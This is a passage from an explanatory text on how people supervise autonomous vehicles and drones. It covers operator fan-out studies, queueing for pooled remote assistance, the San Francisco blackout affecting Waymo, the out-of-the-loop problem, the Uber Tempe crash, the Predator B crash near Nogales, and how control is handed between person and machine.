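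In studies by Porat and colleagues, the number of aircraft one person could supervise depended heavily on the job. Five experienced military operators first monitored only the health of simulated aircraft. With a paper checklist, they found five aircraft exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth. When software flagged abnormal readings and showed every aircraft at once, they noticed most faults within about five seconds and could handle ten aircraft. A later display reduced each aircraft to one icon on a map, and they managed 15 to 17. Another version added graphs for tracing the cause of a fault, but they managed only about ten aircraft because they spent more time on diagnosis.

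Controlling the mission was much harder. Ten experienced operators used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Software flew the aircraft and could lock a camera onto a visible target. Seven of the ten gave up before the end of the four-minute scenarios. In a later study, operators with better tools managed three aircraft, though they used all three to watch the same building. With four aircraft, some operators lost track and ignored one of the video feeds.

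*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer display, a three-dimensional model of a city centre that the pilot sees through a headset. Six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in seven-minute runs. The drones inspected by themselves, but the pilots could change their routes or fly one manually if, for example, it lost GPS. The researchers paused each run three times to ask the pilots about the drones and the mission. The totals in the last row are calculated from the averages per drone.

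| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while keeping their situation awareness. However, most of the decline in pilots' awareness of the drones' status occurred between five and ten drones. An employer who looked only at total output would choose 15 drones and miss that decline. The fall in output per drone is hard to interpret because the site had only 532 inspection points, and the largest fleet had covered nearly all of them.

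The pilots disagreed about the best number of drones. One said five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and he would fly 15 only in a simulator. With 15, several pilots stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and mainly responded to alerts.

### From simulations to working fleets

These limits do not transfer directly to a company's fleet. The tests with mission control lasted minutes, while a remote operator may work for many hours. Researchers also decide how often problems occur, which largely determines neglect time. If a real vehicle needed one minute of help an hour, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 60 or more, but the operator might struggle to stay alert for such rare problems. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so participants may accept risks they would avoid at work.

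Crandall and colleagues point out that the formula omits the time operators take to decide which vehicle to help next, and that average neglect and interaction times cannot describe everything that matters about a vehicle's behaviour. Their more detailed model simulates how each vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, but it still assumes that the vehicles are alike, work independently and receive attention one at a time. A storm or network failure can break the assumption of independence by putting many vehicles in trouble at once.

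Regulators have been cautious about the evidence. ASSURE (2021), a report by a university research alliance, noted that US rules then prohibited one person from operating several small drones at once. The waivers for companies such as Wing are exceptions to that kind of limit. Hancock and others, whom Porat and colleagues quote, objected to the search for ever higher ratios of vehicles to operators because an experiment can show what a design makes possible without showing that anyone should use it.

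### Pooled teams

Fan-out assumes that each person has their own vehicles. A pool like Waymo's instead sends each request to whichever agent is free. Engineers can study such a team with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy model in which tasks are the customers, and operators, software and vehicles are the servers. One server may pass a task to another. For example, an operator may identify a hostile boat and then assign a vehicle to attack it.

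Suppose 70 agents share a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each vehicle averages one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute on average. That creates 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps an average of 50 agents busy and leaves 20 for chance peaks. If requests arrive independently and their lengths vary randomly, only about one request in 200 will have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula (Erlang C). If each agent instead looked after a separate group of about 43 vehicles, roughly seven requests in ten would find the agent busy.

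Pooling also has drawbacks. An agent who has not been watching a car has to work out what is happening before answering, which lengthens the interaction. Scholtz's *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, a study of semi-autonomous vehicles, therefore considered this time separately from the intervention itself. People who share a continuing task also have to coordinate. In Porat and colleagues' study, three operators sharing three aircraft missed 1 per cent of vehicles at the guarded building, while one operator with better tools missed 3 per cent. But the three operators took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with 3.5 for the single operator, and reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent. Sending each request to one agent avoids most of this duplication.

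The large pool can handle chance peaks because independent requests tend to even out, but it struggles when all the vehicles need more help for the same reason. If each vehicle in the illustrative fleet made three requests an hour, 150 requests would arrive each minute. Keeping up would take 150 agents, but there would be only 70, so the queue would at first grow by 80 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 800 vehicles would be waiting, and a new request would wait more than 11 minutes.

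On the same assumptions, the queue would stop growing once more than half the fleet was waiting, because a vehicle waiting at one junction does not reach the next and send another request.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars faced this kind of overload on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes wait for a remote agent's confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, the company set up these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages.

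Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 that some traffic signals had failed by noon but that it saw no notable problems at first. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars began to rise well above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the traffic. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or bring them back to its depots.

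According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed one minute of an agent's time, the work would have kept about 11 agents busy if spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. It would have required 117 agents if all the crossings had happened within one hour. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo has not published how many confirmations its cars requested, but they show why a daily average is a poor guide to the staff needed in an emergency.

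When the commission asked about the blackout at a conference on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

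Over 96 per cent of the stops, some of which were unrelated to dark signals, ended when the car drove on by itself. But that percentage does not measure how long the cars were stopped. The company told KQED that it knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved, and two that emergency workers had moved.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A stalled car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency acknowledged that its records were incomplete and that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

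A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent most of the calls on hold. One lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, though most of those had nothing to do with driverless cars. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

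Reports peaked between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Stopping new trips did not immediately remove cars already stuck in traffic or waiting for an answer. An earlier suspension would probably have helped more, because fewer cars would have reached dark junctions before the queue built up.

The phone line had already proved unreliable during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Fortune quoted Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, calling the December failure an "operational management failure". That description seems fair, since the cars' caution at dark signals was deliberate and Waymo knew they would wait for its agents.

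### Preparing for many requests at once

A company cannot plan its staffing from the average number of requests alone, because of correlated failures, in which one cause makes many vehicles need help at once. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had each sent a request that took one minute to answer, Waymo would have needed 166 agents to answer them all within five minutes. That is more than twice the number it later reported having on duty worldwide, and its cars in other cities would still have needed help.

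Keeping that many agents at work every day would be expensive, and most would have little to do. A company can instead call in extra staff, stop sending cars into the area, or change the software so that cars request help less often. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents and changed the software. Its cars now receive information about power outages, which lets them cross junctions with dark traffic lights with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

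There is a good case for sending fewer requests, although it means fewer human checks when junctions are unusually disorderly. A rule that every uncertain car must wait is less attractive in a large blackout, because agents answer fewer requests in time and each waiting car does more harm, since it can block other traffic. The early alert lets Waymo act before the queue is long, but it only helps if someone promptly decides to reduce the number of cars on the road.

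San Francisco's legislators questioned Waymo about these changes in March 2026. The company apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But it declined to say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), and it did not say how many extra staff it had hired. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency the new arrangements could handle.

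Some supervisors focused on the agents in the Philippines. Thubron reported in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla also used the blackout to promote its own US-based support. Waymo's director of product management replied at the hearing that the agents' location had made no difference. This is plausible because a queue grows when too few agents are free, wherever they work. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, reports that Missy Cummings, whose research on waiting times helped develop the fan-out formula, said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

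California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. The law addresses the hotline but not the queue of cars waiting for agents. San Francisco's agencies asked the commission to go further and require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The agencies expect more disasters, including earthquakes and widespread power and communications outages. If communications failed, agents might be unable to reach the cars even if there were no queue.

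## Why supervisors notice problems late

Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions because too few people were free to respond to them. A supervisor with only one vehicle and plenty of time can also respond too late, because hours of faultless operation give her little reason to watch closely.

The supervisor of a reliable vehicle seldom sees it fail, so her vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, gradually declines. She checks less often, loses situation awareness and gets out of practice at steering. When a fault occurs, she notices it late, needs time to understand it, and may then handle the vehicle badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can also affect someone who has to approve every action, because it depends on how closely the person is following events.

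*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people monitor automation whose reliability stays constant. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engine gauges, sometimes missing a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Participants who had only the gauges to watch did well either way, so part of the problem was competing tasks, which an operator with several drones always has.

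Automation can also hide a developing fault. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the loss, so the pilot did not notice it until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An underwater vehicle could similarly hide a damaged fin by using more and more rudder to stay on course.

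### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave people with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, which requires skills that the automation gives them no chance to practise.

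An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may lack this manual skill and control the process like a beginner. Yet she has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

A supervisor needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must decide with very little information.

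Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Kaber and Endsley give the example of an airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the wings' flaps and slats properly, and the warning system they relied on did not work.

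Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster and weighs more information than its supervisor can, the supervisor cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper's argument relies on other people's studies, and its claim about vigilance is too strong. In the best known of those studies, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and just over a quarter after that. This is a serious decline, but people still caught most of the jumps.

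Her advice on timing has held up better. An operator can shut down a process that runs safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, but one that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Many road vehicles can fail within a few seconds, but their designers have often relied on a person to respond.

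### Testing the out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, software that recommends choices. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from the person deciding alone to the software deciding everything. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

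After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They had taken in the facts on the display about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. Partial automation caused a smaller loss of understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to the change from actively solving a problem to passively watching the system's solution. This is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about the operator's picture of the current situation than for her point about fading skill, because a laboratory session is too short for skill to fade.

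In a later experiment, Kaber and Endsley asked 30 students to remove coloured boxes from a screen before they reached its centre. The boxes moved at different speeds, and there were too many to remove in time. The ten levels of automation divided four jobs between the student and the computer: watching, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation returned control to the student three times for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening.

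Students handled the most boxes when they planned for themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. They did worse when the computer shared the planning. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the researchers' fuller account, reports that automating the final action helped while everything worked, but students recovered less well after a failure if the computer had been doing that part.

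But situation awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options. More automation does not always reduce awareness, so designers have to consider which of the four jobs to automate. The short trials probably understate the problem for real supervisors, who may go weeks without encountering a fault.

### How long it takes to regain control

Most measurements of how quickly people take over come from drivers in simulators. The car drives itself until it asks the person to take control or meets a hazard. Takeover time usually runs from that point until the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel.

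*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and others, found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced one takeover. They responded more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. They also responded faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones.

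Urgent tests can make people look quicker than they normally are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers under no time pressure, and individual takeover times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only watching and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. A system that allowed five seconds would therefore give many of them too little time, even though five seconds is well above the mean in the meta-analysis.

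Traffic makes it harder to take over control from an automated vehicle because the driver has to check more before acting. *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* (Gold, Körber and colleagues, 2016) found that drivers took longer to respond and had more collisions when other cars were nearby.

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds and about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. A company that reports only the takeover time leaves out most of the period in which the driver may make a mistake.

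These results apply only partly to remote supervisors. Someone in a car can feel it brake or swerve and can see the road by looking up. A remote operator relies on delayed video and may first have to work out which vehicle needs help and where it is. Suppose an alert takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs eight seconds to understand the scene and two to decide, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds. A car at 30 mph would travel about 140 metres in those 10.4 seconds.

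Takeover times measured with drivers inside cars probably underestimate how long a remote operator needs to take control of a moving vehicle. These times matter much less if the vehicle has already stopped safely. Waymo's agents usually answer questions and do not need to take over in time to prevent a collision.

Remote operators also differ in when they start paying attention. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish two roles in the supervision of autonomous ships. A backup operator follows incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stands by until the ship's software sends a request for help. The passive operator avoids hours of tedious monitoring but is not alerted to mistakes that the software fails to detect.

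The review of 100 studies finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. Experiments with remote operators can measure more than speed. For example, Xu and colleagues tested what pilots knew about their drones. With larger fleets, the pilots would have had more to find out before taking over any one drone.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person aboard, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

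| Time before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Changes the classification several times, including to an unknown object and a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Identifies a bicycle moving into its path and an imminent collision | Still looking down |
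| About 1 second | Does not brake hard | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 seconds | Still travelling at about 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software used an object's type and past movement to predict its path. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movement and so lost the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

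When the software recognised the danger, the braking Uber allowed it could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the driver instead. The system also delayed its response for a second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about braking for false alarms. The alert therefore reached the driver too late to be useful.

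Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during testing.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 mph. On those figures, Vasquez could have stopped in time if she had noticed Herzberg at least 2.9 seconds before impact. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and Vasquez was looking down from then until the 2.9-second point.

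Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and the camera showed her looking away for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and called this a typical effect of complacency about automation. The case differs from Mackworth's tests, in which people missed things even though they were trying to watch. But a company that asks people to watch a car that usually drives itself can expect some of them to do other things instead.

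Uber had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. It had also removed the second employee from its test cars, which gave the remaining driver more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

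Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber faced no criminal charges. The Yavapai County attorney, who reviewed the case for the local prosecutor, announced in March 2019 that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

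### Monitoring the driver's attention

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could have triggered a warning soon after Vasquez looked down, whether or not the car had identified what was ahead.

Checking for hands on the wheel is cheaper but easier to defeat. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites a study based on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Participants reported that drivers could easily get round the check, and some knowingly misused the system.

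Gaze monitoring can prevent a driver from watching television, but it cannot establish whether she understands that she needs to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 out of 76 still hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

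Gaze monitoring is even harder for a remote operator with ten video feeds. The monitor would have to determine whether she was looking at the right vehicle, which requires knowing which one is in trouble.

### Alarms and displays

Alarms direct attention to the right place, as they did for the operators in Porat and colleagues' study. Their main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a vehicle has one dangerous fault every 1,000 hours and one false alarm every ten hours. The operator would hear about 100 false alarms for each real fault, and might reasonably stop hurrying to respond.

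A less sensitive alarm gives fewer false alarms but may sound later or miss a fault. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms harmed overall performance more than missed faults did, because they made people slower to respond to alarms and less willing to trust the system when it was silent. That result comes from a laboratory task, and a missed fault on a real vehicle could do far more harm than a slow response.

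A graded alarm indicates how likely or urgent a problem is. For example, a drone might show an amber symbol when its battery use is unusual and sound a tone only when it may not get home. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* that alarms indicating likelihood by colour or speech could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Grading still depends on the software's estimate of the risk. Uber's car would have been unlikely to give an early amber warning about an object that its software did not predict would enter its path.

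Displays can also show the vehicle's planned actions, so that a supervisor can object before anything goes wrong. Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that existing displays did not meet supervisors' needs. They warned against keeping screens designed for controlling one vehicle when the job changes to supervising many. They also noted that software which monitors other software gives the supervisor another system to watch.

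Better displays can help. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants chose between plans that software recommended for several unmanned vehicles. They made better choices when the display showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty, and their response time and workload did not increase.

But more detail does not always help. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which very specific explanations of a car's actions exposed its errors and made people more anxious, without making them feel safer. Some of that anxiety may be useful if the car really is making errors. Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer may have to use slower or less efficient methods if a person is to follow its decisions.

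### Practice and injected faults

Regular manual work can restore some attention. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used another flight simulation in which software monitored the engines. Participants initially missed many of the software's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more failures than participants who had not done this manual work. A vehicle may perform less well under manual control, and each change of control can cause confusion about who or what is in charge.

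The periodic task has to involve the skill the supervisor will need. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write readings in a log without noticing what the numbers mean. Pressing a button every few minutes shows that an operator is awake but does not keep her ready to land a drone. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator.

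Trainers can also inject faults into a simulation so operators learn what failure looks like. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this with 24 people in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants who had seen the software fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. They still did not check everything they should have, and the training did not reliably stop them from following bad advice.

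Bainbridge warned that if someone deliberately made a computer fail more often during live work, operators would stop trusting it, and a fake emergency could distract them from a real one. Simulators avoid these risks, but trainers can only simulate faults they have thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

Experience of real failures can also make supervisors step in sooner. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake, steer or take over early because they expected their cars to make mistakes. Acting early probably prevented some crashes, but it may also have hidden the cars' faults from the engineers who needed to fix them.

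## Switching control between person and machine

A handover is a transfer of control between machine and person, or between two people or control stations. It is fairly simple for a safety driver who grabs the wheel early, because the wheel and the road are both in front of her. It can be harder for a remote operator, who may take over through a console whose levers are in the wrong position or may misread what the vehicle is doing. Both problems occurred in 2006, when a US border-patrol aircraft crashed in Arizona after its pilot changed consoles.

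### The steps of a handover

Suppose the survey drone's software can no longer reliably estimate the drone's position, and the pilot in the van has to fly by hand for a while. A sound handover has six steps, and each can fail differently.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software alerts the pilot and gives the reason | The alert comes late or sounds like every other alert |
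| Check readiness | The pilot accepts, and the software checks that her video and controls work | Control passes to a distracted person or a faulty console |
| Match commands | The pilot's controls match what the drone is already doing | A lever in the wrong position changes the drone's behaviour at once |
| Transfer authority | The drone stops obeying the software and starts obeying the pilot | It obeys both, or neither |
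| Confirm | The drone reports who has control, and the pilot checks that it responds | The pilot has control without knowing it, or thinks she has it when she does not |
| Return | The software takes control back after the same checks | It resumes a plan that is out of date |

The control levers should be set correctly before the transfer, because the drone will act on their positions as soon as the pilot has control. The software also has to keep flying until the pilot has confirmed, which may take many seconds, judging by the takeover times measured in drivers. If she never answers, the software should keep control and put the drone into its fallback state, because releasing control with no one at the station would be worse.

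### One party in control of each function

Exactly one party should have authority over each function at any moment. If the pilot descends to look at a roof while the software is still holding the planned height, their commands will conflict. If the pilot thinks the software is in control while the software is waiting for the pilot's commands, the drone may keep following its last command until it hits something. Different parties can still control different functions. For example, a pilot can point the camera while the software flies the drone.

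Switching control over a radio link is harder because the message that transfers control may not arrive. If the old controller gives up control when it sends the message, and the message is lost, nobody is in control. If it waits for a reply, and the reply is lost, both controllers may act as if they are in control. The vehicle should therefore keep the record of who has authority and reject commands from anyone else. The border-patrol aircraft had a simple rule of this kind. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), it ignored commands sent by satellite while its direct radio link was also active.

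Mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the vehicle is in, often starts with a display that shows the mode the operator last requested instead of the mode the vehicle reports. For example, a drone with a low battery may switch itself from manual flight to flying home. If the screen still shows "manual", the pilot may push the stick, get no response and conclude that the link has failed. Pushing harder could be dangerous if the drone then returns to manual flight with the stick at full deflection. A better display shows the requested and reported modes separately, with the age of the last report.

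### The crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection's Predator B was patrolling near the Mexican border. Its pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, and sat in a ground station in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. If the pilot's console failed, he could switch control of the aircraft to the other.

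The lever on each console worked differently depending on whether the console was used to fly the aircraft or operate the camera. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel into the engine, the middle position cut it off, and the back position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle to lock the setting. Transferring control of the aircraft to that console with the lever still in the middle would therefore stop the engine.

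About half an hour into the pilot's second spell at the controls, his console froze. He checked the ignition and the stabilisation system on the camera console, the first two items on the checklist for changing consoles. The other three items were steps for matching the levers. He had not consulted the checklist, and he later told investigators that he was in a "hurry".

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
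| 3:32:57 | Control moves to the camera console |
| 3:32:58 | The recorder shows the lever in the stop position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a lower screen |
| 3:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft |
| About 3:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. The engine warning was on another screen, among several other warnings in no order of priority. It sounded the same as every other warning, and a technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

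The crew thought that the new console had frozen too, because they had little indication of whether it was working. Recorded data later showed that it had not frozen. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. He had about two minutes between the warning and the loss of data.

Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the aircraft's lost-link procedure, in which it would climb and follow a preset route until they regained contact. The procedure needed a working engine. The aircraft began the route but kept descending until hills blocked the direct radio link. To save its battery, it had also shut down its satellite link and the transponder that identified it to air traffic controllers. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

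The board gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The agency had allowed him to fly this aircraft only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the ground or flight exercises on handovers.

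His omission was a mistake, but a predictable one. A log in the station listed 16 console lockups since December. After two lockups on the evening of the flight, a technician swapped the processor cards between the consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the other console. In July 2004, a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had lost engine power during a change of operating positions, although its crew restarted the engine.

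After the crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagreed. This is a better safeguard than another checklist reminder because it still works when the pilot is in a hurry. A frozen console may be unable to report its lever positions, so the system could instead compare the levers on the console taking over with the last commands the aircraft received. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not assess the proposed change because the agency and General Atomics had not released the details it had requested.

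### Making the change smooth

A handover to software needs matching too. Many automatic controllers calculate a command from the current error plus a stored correction that they build up over time:

command = gain × error + stored correction

Suppose the pilot of an underwater vehicle is holding the rudder at 6 degrees against a cross-current. The autopilot takes over with a heading error of 1 degree, a gain of 2 and nothing stored. Its first command is 2 degrees, so the rudder jumps by 4 degrees and the vehicle swings off course. Engineers prevent this by setting the stored correction at the moment of transfer:

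stored correction = outgoing command − gain × error = 6 − 2 × 1 = 4

If the operator's last command was 6 degrees, the autopilot's first command is also 6 degrees, and it adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The autopilot's target depth must also be reset to the vehicle's current depth. If an older, deeper target is still in memory, the vehicle will continue smoothly at first and then dive.

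When a person takes over from the machine, software can't preset the position of their hand, so the controls have to handle any difference between the lever's position and the current setting. A motor can move the lever to that setting before the transfer. Alternatively, the vehicle can ignore the lever until the operator has moved it to the current setting, or treat the lever's movements as changes to that setting.

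Matching the new controller's command to the outgoing one assumes that the outgoing command is sound. If software hands over control because it is steering towards a wall, copying its command keeps the vehicle heading for the wall. In that case, the vehicle should brake or enter another fallback state before handing over control.

### Stopping control from flickering

When software decides who should be in control, small changes in a measurement can switch control back and forth. Suppose a drone's software takes over when radio link quality falls below 50 per cent and gives control back when it rises above 50. If the quality varied between 49 and 51, control would switch constantly, and the pilot would never know whether her next stick movement would control the drone.

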